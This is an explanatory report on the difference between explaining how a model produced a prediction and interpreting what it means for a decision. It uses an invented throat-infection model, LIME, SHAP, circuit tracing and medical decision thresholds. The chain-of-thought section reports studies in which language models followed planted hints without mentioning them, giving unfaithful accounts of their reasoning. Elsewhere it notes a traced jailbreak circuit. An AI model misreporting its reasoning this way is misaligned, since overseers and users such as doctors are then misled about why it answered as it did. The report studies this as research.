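# Explainability versus interpretability in machine learning: how a prediction was produced and what it means

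## A prediction and the two questions people ask about it

Explainability and interpretability are properties that people want in machine learning systems, which are computer programs that make predictions from patterns in data. Both concern what a person can understand about a prediction, and many researchers use the words interchangeably. David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between them. In the report, a system is explainable if someone can describe how it arrived at an output, and interpretable if the person who receives the output can tell what it means for the purpose at hand.

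Broniatowski illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. One question is how the light came on, and the answer is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The other is what the light means for the driver, and the answer is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act on the second answer without knowing anything about fuel, but may have no idea what to do with only the first.

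The mechanic, however, needs the answer about the process. To repair the car, the mechanic connects a special tool and reads a diagnostic code, which can show whether the engine has a real fault or the sensor has an electrical one. The answer a person needs therefore depends a good deal on the person's task.

### From data to a decision

A machine learning model is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction, called the output. A developer chooses the rule's general form and collects training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the rule, called parameters, until the predictions fit those cases well. The developer then tests the model on cases that were not used in training. If it does well enough, it is used on new cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

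A system's output may be a decision or only inform one. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a companion report from NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) count both the outcome a system delivers and the action it takes as output. In an automated car, the output can be the driving itself, with no person deciding whether to act on the prediction. In a clinic, the model usually shows a number or a recommendation on a screen, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug.

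The form of the rule determines whether anyone can follow the path from features to output. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, a calculation that a person could redo on paper. Broniatowski gives linear models as an example of "white-box" models. A black-box model is one whose inner workings people cannot access or understand. The standard example is the deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations and may have billions of parameters, none of them labeled with its purpose. People can measure how often such a model is right in testing, but they have to trust that it will do as well in the world.

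That trust can be misplaced. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions a model for detecting whales in sound recordings that turned out to rely on artifacts in the audio files rather than on the sounds themselves. The flaw did not show in the model's score on the test data and was found only after someone asked how the model reached its answers.

The people who build the largest models don't have a privileged view of them either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI company now has a team working to find out what its own models are doing. Broniatowski again draws a comparison with cars. In the 1950s a mechanically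 minded owner could often find and fix a fault alone, but by the early 2000s even diagnosing one took specialised tools.

Many predictions raise neither question. Molnar's chapter on the *Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of software that reads addresses on envelopes. Years of experience show that it works, and nobody is seeking further insight into the task. A film recommendation can be wrong without much harm. People start asking when a mistake would have consequences for them, or when they have to make a choice based on the output.

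### A model for throat infections

The model in this example is invented, and so are its numbers. It estimates the chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial rather than viral. An antibiotic may help with a bacterial infection but will not help with a viral one.

The model is a logistic regression, a common white-box method for questions with two possible answers. Its four features are signs that the patient either has or does not have. The calculation starts from a fixed number, the intercept, and adds a weight for each sign present. The patient in the example has a fever, a cough and swollen nodes in the neck, but no pus on the tonsils.

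| | Weight | Present in this patient? | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | (always counts) | −3.0 |
| Fever | +0.8 | yes | +0.8 |
| Cough | −0.6 | yes | −0.6 |
| Swollen neck nodes | +0.4 | yes | +0.4 |
| Pus on the tonsils | +1.5 | no | 0 |
| **Total (log-odds)** | | | **−2.4** |

The total is in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when the probability is 50%, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower.

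A doctor will want a probability, and one more step supplies it. Molnar's chapter on *Logistic Regression* gives the formula, the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) = 1 / (1 + e^2.4) ≈ 1 / 12.02 ≈ 0.083

The model's output for this patient is therefore 8.3%. For a patient with none of the four signs, the total would be the intercept, −3.0, and the probability 4.7%. Three of the signs have positive weights and raise the estimate, while cough has a negative weight and lowers it because a cough makes a viral infection more likely.

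Whether the 8.3% is reliable is a separate question, which depends on the model's calibration. If the model is well calibrated, then among a large number of patients who receive this figure, about eight in a hundred will have a bacterial infection. *Logistic Regression* advises users to check whether "60% really means 60%", because the formula doesn't guarantee it. This example uses invented numbers, which can't be checked in this way, so it assumes the figure is sound.

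Broniatowski describes a similar case, an AI system that advises doctors on antibiotics for nose and throat infections. It also uses logistic regression, but he gives no weights, only a probability of 5% to 10% and the resulting recommendation not to prescribe. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes three real models of this sort, one of them a logistic regression, that other researchers built from the records of emergency patients at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. Each model sorted patients into "viral" and "possibly bacterial" using a chosen cut-off between 0.6 and 0.675, and an app used the three results to advise the doctor either not to prescribe or to consider an antibiotic.

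The first question is what process and which inputs led the invented model to predict 8.3%. The table gives the complete answer. The second question is what 8.3% means for the decision at hand, including how bad and how likely the possible outcomes are. Whether 8.3% is low enough to send the patient home without an antibiotic depends on how ill the patient could become if the infection is bacterial after all, on the drug's side effects, and on the harm that needless prescriptions do to other people by breeding resistant bacteria. None of this is in the weights, so a doctor who has studied every number in the model still has to answer the second question. The example uses a white box because, with a neural network, readers could easily assume that seeing inside it would answer the second question too.

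### Who asks which question

The 8.3% prediction matters to at least three people. The developer built the model and has to keep it working. The doctor, as the decision-maker, must choose whether to prescribe, and the patient experiences the consequences.

Developers mostly need to know how a prediction was produced. According to Broniatowski, they have to understand how a system works to find and fix its flaws. Suppose training had given cough a large positive weight. A developer who saw that and knew something about throats would suspect the data. The same finding would be of little immediate use to the patient, except perhaps as a reason to distrust the model.

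People who use a system but didn't build it often just assume, Broniatowski writes, that the developers implemented the algorithm correctly and trained it on representative data. They tend to ask instead about their own work. An immigration lawyer may ask about the legal implications of an algorithm that reviews visa applications, and a financial analyst about the financial implications of one that rates credit. The doctor belongs in this group, and so, in a different way, do applicants for a job, a visa or a loan, who want to know what standards the system uses to judge them and whether they have a chance.

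A person's role doesn't fully determine which question they ask. An applicant turned down by a bank will often ask how the decision was made, and *Importance of Interpretability* suggests that the applicant needs to be told at least one main cause. Broniatowski also says that his division is not absolute. A developer who knows medicine may immediately see what a model's weights imply for treatment, while one who doesn't may meet an accuracy target without understanding how a wrong prediction would affect a patient. Phillips and colleagues add that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system, so a doctor may want different things from the same screen in the second year than in the first week.

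### Where the distinction comes from

NIST, the US government's institute for measurement and technical standards, would struggle to set a standard for a property with no agreed definition. According to NIST's *AI Research* (2020), its explainability programme set out to deal with a "complex entanglement of terminology and taxonomy". Outside pressure also came from laws in the United States and Europe that called for explanations of automated decisions, and from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, which was funding a programme called eXplainable AI. Engineers who wanted to comply had to choose among several conflicting definitions.

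Broniatowski, a researcher at George Washington University, wrote his report at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and published it in April 2021. He drew on experimental psychology, above all fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the exact detail of a piece of information alongside its simple meaning. He wanted to treat explainability and interpretability as separate requirements so that designers could specify each one and regulators could eventually measure whether a system meets it. The report reviews earlier research and builds an argument on it, but it presents no new experiment and has no binding force. NIST adopted the distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI, which is now under revision.

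The wider field has not adopted Broniatowski's distinction. In 2025 he and his colleagues still described the two notions as "often conflated", and some of the most active research today uses the terms differently. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for trying to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave as it does. Axios describes it for a general readership as looking at the wiring inside a model. Broniatowski would call both explainability, since they concern the process behind an output, not its meaning for a user. The rest of this report uses the two words in his sense, except when discussing another author's usage.

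## Explaining how a prediction was produced

An explanation in Broniatowski's sense is correct if it accurately describes how the program worked. Checking it means comparing it with the implementation (the rule, the numbers in it and the data behind them), regardless of what the output may mean to a doctor or a loan applicant.

Explanations can be more or less detailed. Broniatowski gives the example of a program that sorts job applicants and has marked one "not eligible". A short explanation is that the program picked out a set of minimally acceptable profiles from its training data, and that this applicant's qualifications were weaker overall than those profiles. A longer one gives the parameters that determine how much each qualification counts. Neither explanation shows whether the program is good at finding people for the job. To judge that, the employer would have to check its error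 rate and whether it sorts people by age or race.

Phillips and colleagues require explanations to be correct. They call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. The explanation of a diagnosis can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, and vice versa. Many researchers call explanation accuracy "faithfulness". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which an account is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

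### The 8.3%, factor by factor

An explanation of the invented throat-infection model can be completely faithful because the whole calculation fits in a few lines. The calculation is easier to follow in odds than in log-odds. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so each weight becomes a multiplier, which is e raised to the power of the weight. The intercept of −3.0 becomes baseline odds of 0.050, or about 1 to 20.

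| Step | Multiplier | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no signs | | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| Fever | × 2.23 | 0.111 | 10.0% |
| Cough | × 0.55 | 0.061 | 5.7% |
| Swollen neck nodes | × 1.49 | 0.091 | 8.3% |

The multipliers are invented, but their directions are correct. *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, a systematic review, pooled studies of adults with sore throats. Fever was 1.65 times as common in patients with strep throat, a bacterial infection, as in the others, and cough was only about half as common.

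Fever multiplies the odds by 2.23 regardless of the order in which the signs are added, but its effect in percentage points depends on that order. It adds 5.3 points if it comes first, as in the table, but only 4.4 if it comes last, because the other two signs alone give a prediction of 3.9%. So even in a model this simple, fever's contribution in percentage points has no single value.

Several of the theories that Broniatowski reviews treat explanation as contrastive, an answer to "why this rather than that?" A doctor who expected a much higher probability might ask why the model gave 8.3% and not something near 30%. The answer is that the patient has no pus on the tonsils. Pus would multiply the odds by another 4.48, to 0.407, and raise the probability to 29%. If the patient instead had no cough, the probability would rise only to 14%.

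These answers explain how the model reached the figure and, in the causal sense, why. The fever raised the estimate. Anyone with the model can check this by deleting the fever from the input and leaving everything else unchanged, which lowers the output to 3.9%.

An explanation of a prediction describes cause and effect in the model's arithmetic, not in the patient's body. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated hospital patients in whom diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, while insulin itself had no effect on the kidneys. They then trained a model on 20,000 of these patients without including diabetes as an input. It predicted kidney disease well, and an insulin prescription was the input that contributed most. This described the model accurately, but it would be dangerous as medical advice, since a patient who stopped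 taking insulin would get a lower risk estimate and probably worse health.

The model also reversed the effect of age. Ageing raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulation, but the model lowered its estimate for older patients because everyone in the data was in hospital and older people had other reasons to be there. Carriero and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for causes in the world and would call everything in this section description. Whichever word is used, the way a feature changes a model's estimate may not match the way it affects the disease.

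### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Printing out the weights of a deep neural network would be as faithful as the table above, but it wouldn't help anyone understand a prediction. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, only need to run the model on various inputs and record the outputs. Both produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one prediction.

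LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It relies on the fact that even a very crooked curve looks nearly straight from close up. For a single prediction, the method works like this:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some parts removed at random. In a photo, this means painting patches grey.
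3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of parts (ten, for instance). The weights of this small model are the explanation.

LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π weights examples by their resemblance to the case being explained, L measures how poorly g matches f near that case, and Ω penalises complexity. The penalty is needed because a longer explanation could match the original model better, but fewer people could understand it.

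SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows its arithmetic from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised a way in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each had contributed. In the comparison that Molnar's chapter on *Shapley Values* draws, the features are the players and the prediction is the game. The score of feature i is

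φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

There are n features, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is how much the expected prediction changes when the value of feature i becomes known too. That change can depend on which features were already known, as it did with the fever, so the formula averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. With four signs there are 24 orders.

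Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that assign each feature a score and add the scores up, this formula is the only one with the following three properties. The scores add up exactly to the model's output. A feature whose value is missing from the input gets a score of zero. If the model is changed so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, that feature's score doesn't fall.

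For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The starting point is the average prediction. Applying this to the throat model requires averages, so suppose that half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, 40% have swollen nodes and 20% have pus. The average prediction is then −2.44 in log-odds.

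| Sign | Weight | Patient's value minus average | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | +0.8 | 1 − 0.5 | +0.40 |
| Cough | −0.6 | 1 − 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Swollen neck nodes | +0.4 | 1 − 0.4 | +0.24 |
| Pus on the tonsils | +1.5 | 0 − 0.2 | −0.30 |
| **Average prediction plus scores** | | | **−2.40** |

The total is still −2.4, but it is divided differently. Pus contributed nothing in the original table because this patient has none. In the SHAP table, its absence lowers the estimate as much as the cough does. Both tables are right. The original compares the patient with someone who has no signs, while SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, who has some chance of pus. A list of contributions is hard to interpret without knowing what the patient is being compared with.

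Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for models with many features, because each added feature doubles the number of feature groups, and 30 features already make more than a billion. Software instead estimates the values from a sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee found that a LIME-style regression also yields Shapley values if a particular formula replaces LIME's weighting. Most models can't accept missing inputs, so the software fills in the features left out of a group with values from other cases, usually assuming that the features are independent.

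### The husky in the snow

The best-known result of such a method concerns a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be relying on snow.

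The students then saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards the answer. For the misclassified husky, these patches were snow. Three students still trusted the classifier, and 25 now mentioned the snow. The test had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed more on a second look, but the shift is large. The test demonstrates that people with training can find a planted flaw, but it is weaker evidence that they would find one nobody had planted.

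Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a flaw they did not plant, in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages, but anyone going by test accuracy alone would have rejected it because it scored only 88.6% on the original test.

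### Is a stand-in an explanation?

Broniatowski accepts that a data scientist could use the snow explanation to repair the classifier, but he objects that LIME replaces an account of the original model's mechanism with an account of a simpler model whose results are only correlated with the original's. The snow explanation gives no information about how the classifier would do on photos without snow, and the user can't tell from it where the simpler model stops matching the original. Broniatowski compares this to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's engineers applied a model outside the range in which it held and concluded that a piece of foam had done the wing no serious harm. He thinks SHAP shares most of these weaknesses. Cynthia Rudin's case for using readable models in the first place starts from a similar worry.

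Ribeiro and colleagues had partly answered this when they introduced LIME. They concede that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and they claim the narrower property of local fidelity, meaning that the stand-in should behave like the original for inputs close to the one in question. To test this, they trained models that used at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features the explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The researchers add that a user can measure how well the stand-in matches the original on the altered copies, and can distrust it when the match is poor.

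This defence is limited because the models in the test were small logistic regressions and decision trees, which people can read without help. Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist, made the point more generally in a conference talk, according to a summary by Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University. SHAP provably gets the right answer for models that add up a separate effect for each feature, but in a deep network features act in combination, and each score becomes an average over a vast number of combinations. For example, suppose a model raises the log-odds by 1 only if a patient has both fever and pus. For a patient with both signs, compared with one who has neither, the Shapley formula gives each sign 0.5. The sum is correct, but the scores don't show that fever alone does nothing.

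*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two checkable conditions for settling such disputes. Agreement requires the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input, and validity requires those changes to be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. It is doubtful that LIME's grey patches meet the validity condition, because few image classifiers have trained on photos with grey holes. A change in the output may therefore be caused by the hole rather than the missing snow.

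Broniatowski's objection is therefore stronger for some models than for others. It doesn't apply to the throat model, because that model's SHAP scores come directly from its weights. For a network with thousands of interacting inputs, a list of scores is better treated as a lead to investigate than as a description of the mechanism, though such a lead can still be useful, as it was for the newsgroup classifier.

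### Tracing computations inside language models

Researchers have also tried to identify the mechanism inside the model that produces a prediction. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, part of a field called mechanistic interpretability. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as identifying which internal features of a language model caused a particular output and how those features affected one another. These features are patterns of activity inside the network, not inputs like fever or cough.

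*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a procedure for tracing how a prompt led to an answer. Each number inside the network takes part in many computations at once, which makes it impossible to interpret. Researchers therefore build a replacement model, which re-expresses the activity in certain layers as many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They run a prompt through this model, note the active features, and draw an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows from the words of the prompt through these features to the answer. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by that feature's influence on the one it points to. This is the same weight-times-value product as in the throat model, repeated across thousands of internal steps.

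The graph shows far more of the mechanism than LIME or SHAP can, but it comes from a replacement model. *WASD* (2026) describes this model as an approximation of the original, so it can be wrong. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, warns that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict how the original model behaves. To check, the researchers switched off single features in the original generator and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They judged the match comparable to earlier results from a similar test on a language model. However, the graphs came from 86 hand-picked case studies, so the result may make the method look more accurate than it is.

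Labels are another weak point. An arrow between two features explains little until somebody works out what the features represent, and a wrong label would make a correct graph misleading. According to Arora and colleagues, all earlier circuit tracing relied on people examining each feature by hand without a fixed procedure. Their system, ADAG, automates this work. It groups features that play similar roles, and a language model then describes each group in words and scores the description. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ADAG found groups responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that got the model to give harmful advice, and the researchers could steer the model's behaviour by adjusting those groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labelling.

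Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, consider the method more conclusive than tests that only observe behaviour, but labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. For now, it is too slow for a hospital to attach a traced graph to every prediction.

### The reasons language models write

A much easier way to get an explanation is to read what the language model itself writes. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that anyone can read, before they answer. This text is an output of the model like any other, so it isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer, even though it reads like an explanation of how the model got there.

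Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint. They give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's choice, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the kind of hint, and models mentioned an answer suggested by another person only 53.9% of the time. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

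These figures depend partly on the scoring method. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by up to 12.9 percentage points. It also matters which text one reads, because reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed the model, and found that they diverged in 55.4%. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in Young's ranking, the figure was 92.5%. A user who sees only the final answer may get a much less faithful explanation than a researcher who reads both texts.

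*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements. The written reasoning should determine the answer, it should contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and altering it should change the answer. A model that follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it fails the second requirement.

Jia and Mu tested whether altering a model's written reasoning changes its answer. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the error should carry through to it. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school-level maths problems, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. To make sure that the type of error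 was not responsible, they also altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those errors carried through.

On easy problems, the written steps had little effect, and the model got the right answer whether or not they made sense. It relied on them more on hard problems. In some of the remaining cases, the model noticed the error and corrected it in writing, which should not count against it. Jia and Mu also note that they measured whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network. A text could therefore pass their test and still omit much of that computation.

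Stated reasons can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people catch bad behaviour even if it reflects the computation imperfectly. Stated reasons can also be checked. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* compares traced graphs with the written reasoning to find cases where the two disagree. But a doctor who asks a language model why it advised against an antibiotic, and gets a fluent paragraph about cough and fever, shouldn't assume that those symptoms led to the advice.

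### Where the explanation stops

With the throat model, the doctor has no such worry, because the multipliers are the mechanism, but still has to decide whether to prescribe. That decision is separate from the prediction, as a real model shows. *Efficiency of a clinical prediction model for selective rapid testing in children* describes a logistic regression that estimates the chance of strep throat from a child's signs and symptoms. The researchers chose two cut-offs after building the model. Below 12%, the doctor neither tests nor prescribes. Above 85%, the doctor prescribes without a test. In between, the child gets a rapid test, and an antibiotic only if the result is positive.

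With those cut-offs, a patient at 8.3% would go home without a test or an antibiotic. The same patient would get the test with a lower cut-off of 5%, even though the weights, multipliers and SHAP scores would be identical.

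## Saying what a prediction means for a decision

The choice of cut-off has to be based on what the output means to the person using it. Broniatowski defines interpretation as a person's ability to make sense of something, such as a model's output, to make a decision. By this definition, an interpretable model describes what its output means to users in context. That context includes the system's functional purpose (the job its designers built it to do) and its users' goals, values and preferences.

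An explanation is wrong if it misdescribes the calculation, but an interpretation can be wrong even when the calculation is right, for example if it leads a doctor to prescribe a drug that will probably do more harm than good. Extra detail can make an explanation more complete, whereas Broniatowski wants an interpretable system to give only as much detail as the user needs for a consequential decision.

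He illustrates this with a rain forecast of 6.1342%. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach needs to know that there is essentially no chance of rain, and the four decimal places don't help. They already know that a beach without rain is fun. A meteorologist who examined the model's coefficients might recognise an approaching cold front and make other plans.

### Gist and verbatim

Broniatowski takes his account of meaning from fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and decision-making. One of its main proponents, the psychologist Valerie Reyna, explains it in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (2018). People form two kinds of mental representation of what they see or read. A verbatim representation is the exact wording or number, such as "8.3%". A gist is the bottom-line meaning, such as "virtually no risk".

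On this theory, people form the gist and the exact version at the same time, rather than deriving the gist from the exact version. If they did derive it, a precise figure with a full explanation might be enough, because users could work out the meaning from it. Reyna thinks someone can know all the facts and still miss what they mean together.

Gists vary in precision. The simplest are categorical and distinguish some from none. Ordinal gists distinguish more from less. Reyna argues that most adults decide by using the simplest representation that separates their options, and turn to exact quantities only when they have to. Researchers who test the theory therefore ask crude questions. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, people rated the risks of a flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high.

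Reyna's main example is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $390,000 more on average, but many people take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance at $5 million.

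Standard economic theory treats this as inconsistent, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from each. The choices make sense in terms of gist. The first is between some money for certain and possibly no money, and some is better than none. In the second, both options may pay nothing, so the categorical gist can't separate them, and people use the ordinal gist instead, in which more money is better than less.

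As the example shows, a gist leads to a decision only when someone applies a value to it. Reyna thinks people store their values as simple principles, such as "saving lives is good", and that the gist of a situation prompts people to recall them. If she is right, the wording of an output affects which values the user recalls.

The theory also holds that people rely on gist more as they gain experience. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* cites a comparison by Reyna and Lloyd in which expert cardiologists were better than medical students at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but used fewer kinds of information. Helm, McCormick and Reyna, in *Expert Decision making*, point out that experts are prone to many of the same biases as lay people. Relying on gist therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the gist can be wrong.

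### When is 8.3% low enough?

The patient's 8.3% prediction could have either of two categorical gists: virtually no chance that the infection is bacterial, or some chance. Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't supply a number that separates the two. Medical decision theory supplies one with its action threshold, the probability above which acting on a prediction does more good than harm.

Let p be the probability that the infection is bacterial, B the benefit of treating a patient who has a bacterial infection, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Prescribing then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

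p × B = (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p = H / (H + B)

The doctor should prescribe if the probability that the patient has the disease is higher than 1 / (1 + B/H). B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. H is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give this formula in *The threshold model revisited* and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer.

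We can work out both for the throat infection with some more invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of otherwise healthy patients with an untreated bacterial infection develop a serious complication, and that an antibiotic prevents half of these complications. The drug causes a side effect in 2% of the people who take it, and for now we treat this side effect as equal in harm to the complication. For a patient with weak immunity, suppose that the risk of the complication is 80% and everything else is the same.

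| | Otherwise healthy | Weak immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Complications per 100 untreated bacterial infections | 20 | 80 |
| Complications that treatment prevents | 10 | 40 |
| Side effects per 100 patients treated | 2 | 2 |
| B (complications prevented minus side effects) | 8 | 38 |
| H (side effects alone) | 2 | 2 |
| **Threshold, H / (H + B)** | **20%** | **5%** |
| **Answer at 8.3%** | **Do not prescribe** | **Prescribe** |

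B is 4 times H for the first patient and 19 times H for the second. The model gives both patients the same prediction and the same explanation, but the right decision is different for each. Of 1,000 otherwise healthy patients with a predicted risk of 8.3%, about 83 have a bacterial infection. Treating all 1,000 would prevent about 8 complications and cause 20 side effects. If the 1,000 patients had weak immunity, treating them would prevent about 33 complications and still cause 20 side effects.

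Doctors who have no exact figures for B and H can estimate their ratio instead. A probability of 8.3% means odds of about 1 to 11, so prescribing is worthwhile only if the benefit to a patient who needs the drug is more than 11 times the harm to one who doesn't.

Patients may not agree that the complication and the side effect are equally bad. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this with a weight, here called V, for how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the disease's:

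threshold = (V × risk of side effect) / (share of complications prevented × risk of complication)

For the otherwise healthy patient, this is (1 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.20), which is 20% again. If the patient considers the side effect only a quarter as bad as the complication, V is 0.25 and the threshold falls to 5%. This patient should get the antibiotic, although their medical situation is the same as before. The model supplies only the probability. The decision also depends on the severity of the outcomes, which has to come from medical research, and on values, which have to come from the patient.

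The user also has to know which event the probability refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the usual formula doesn't work when a disease is defined by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots, because the severity of the outcome would count twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. In such cases, the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of outcomes that treatment prevents. With the figures above, that is 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. If the 8.3% were the chance of the complication rather than of a bacterial infection, the doctor should prescribe even for the otherwise healthy patient.

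Besides treating or doing nothing, doctors can often order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this choice, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating. The cut-offs of 12% and 85% for children with sore throats follow the same pattern.

Reyna is wary of decisions that rest entirely on averages like these, because a patient usually faces the choice once, with no later outcomes to offset a catastrophe. But she writes that expected value "must be kept in mind and combined with gist". The threshold is useful for checking a gist. "Virtually no chance" is a fair summary of 8.3% when the threshold is 20%, but a dangerous one when it is 5%.

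### Putting the answer into words

In Broniatowski's antibiotic example, the chance of a bacterial infection is 5% to 10%. The system outputs three statements: the likelihood that antibiotics would help is "virtually nil", they could have uncomfortable side effects, and using them unnecessarily could harm others. It then recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests. Broniatowski ties each statement to a value, for example that getting better is good and that side effects are bad.

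The first statement is about probability, and the other two are about H. None of them covers how bad it would be to leave a bacterial infection untreated, which mostly determines B. The wording therefore suits the otherwise healthy patient but could mislead the doctor of someone with weak immunity. Broniatowski acknowledges that an expert might prescribe for an especially susceptible patient or decide that it's better to be safe than sorry, and that a doctor would probably follow up if the symptoms didn't clear.

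A fuller interpretation of the 8.3% might read: "A bacterial infection is unlikely (about 8 in 100 patients like this one). For an otherwise healthy patient, an antibiotic would probably do more harm than good. If the patient has weak immunity, consider prescribing. Reassess if the symptoms don't improve." This leaves out the model's weights, but the doctor can see from it when the advice would change.

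The same probability can also have a gist that favours the drug. According to Reyna, both emergency patients and physicians have endorsed "why not take a risk" on antibiotics, even when they knew the infection was probably viral. The reasoning is that the patient is already ill, the drug might help, and the downside seems small. She suggests persuading clinicians that the chance of a bacterial infection is nil and that the chance of side effects isn't. This would be fair if the chance of a bacterial infection were 0.1%, but it would be untrue at 8.3%.

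Doctors do prescribe antibiotics at low probabilities. *Quality assessment in general practice* found that many patients received them when they met only one of the criteria for treatment, although guidelines required two or three. The paper mentions a "just in case" approach and real or perceived pressure from patients as possible reasons. A better-worded prediction might help with "just in case" prescribing but would probably do less about pressure from patients.

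### A rejected rental application

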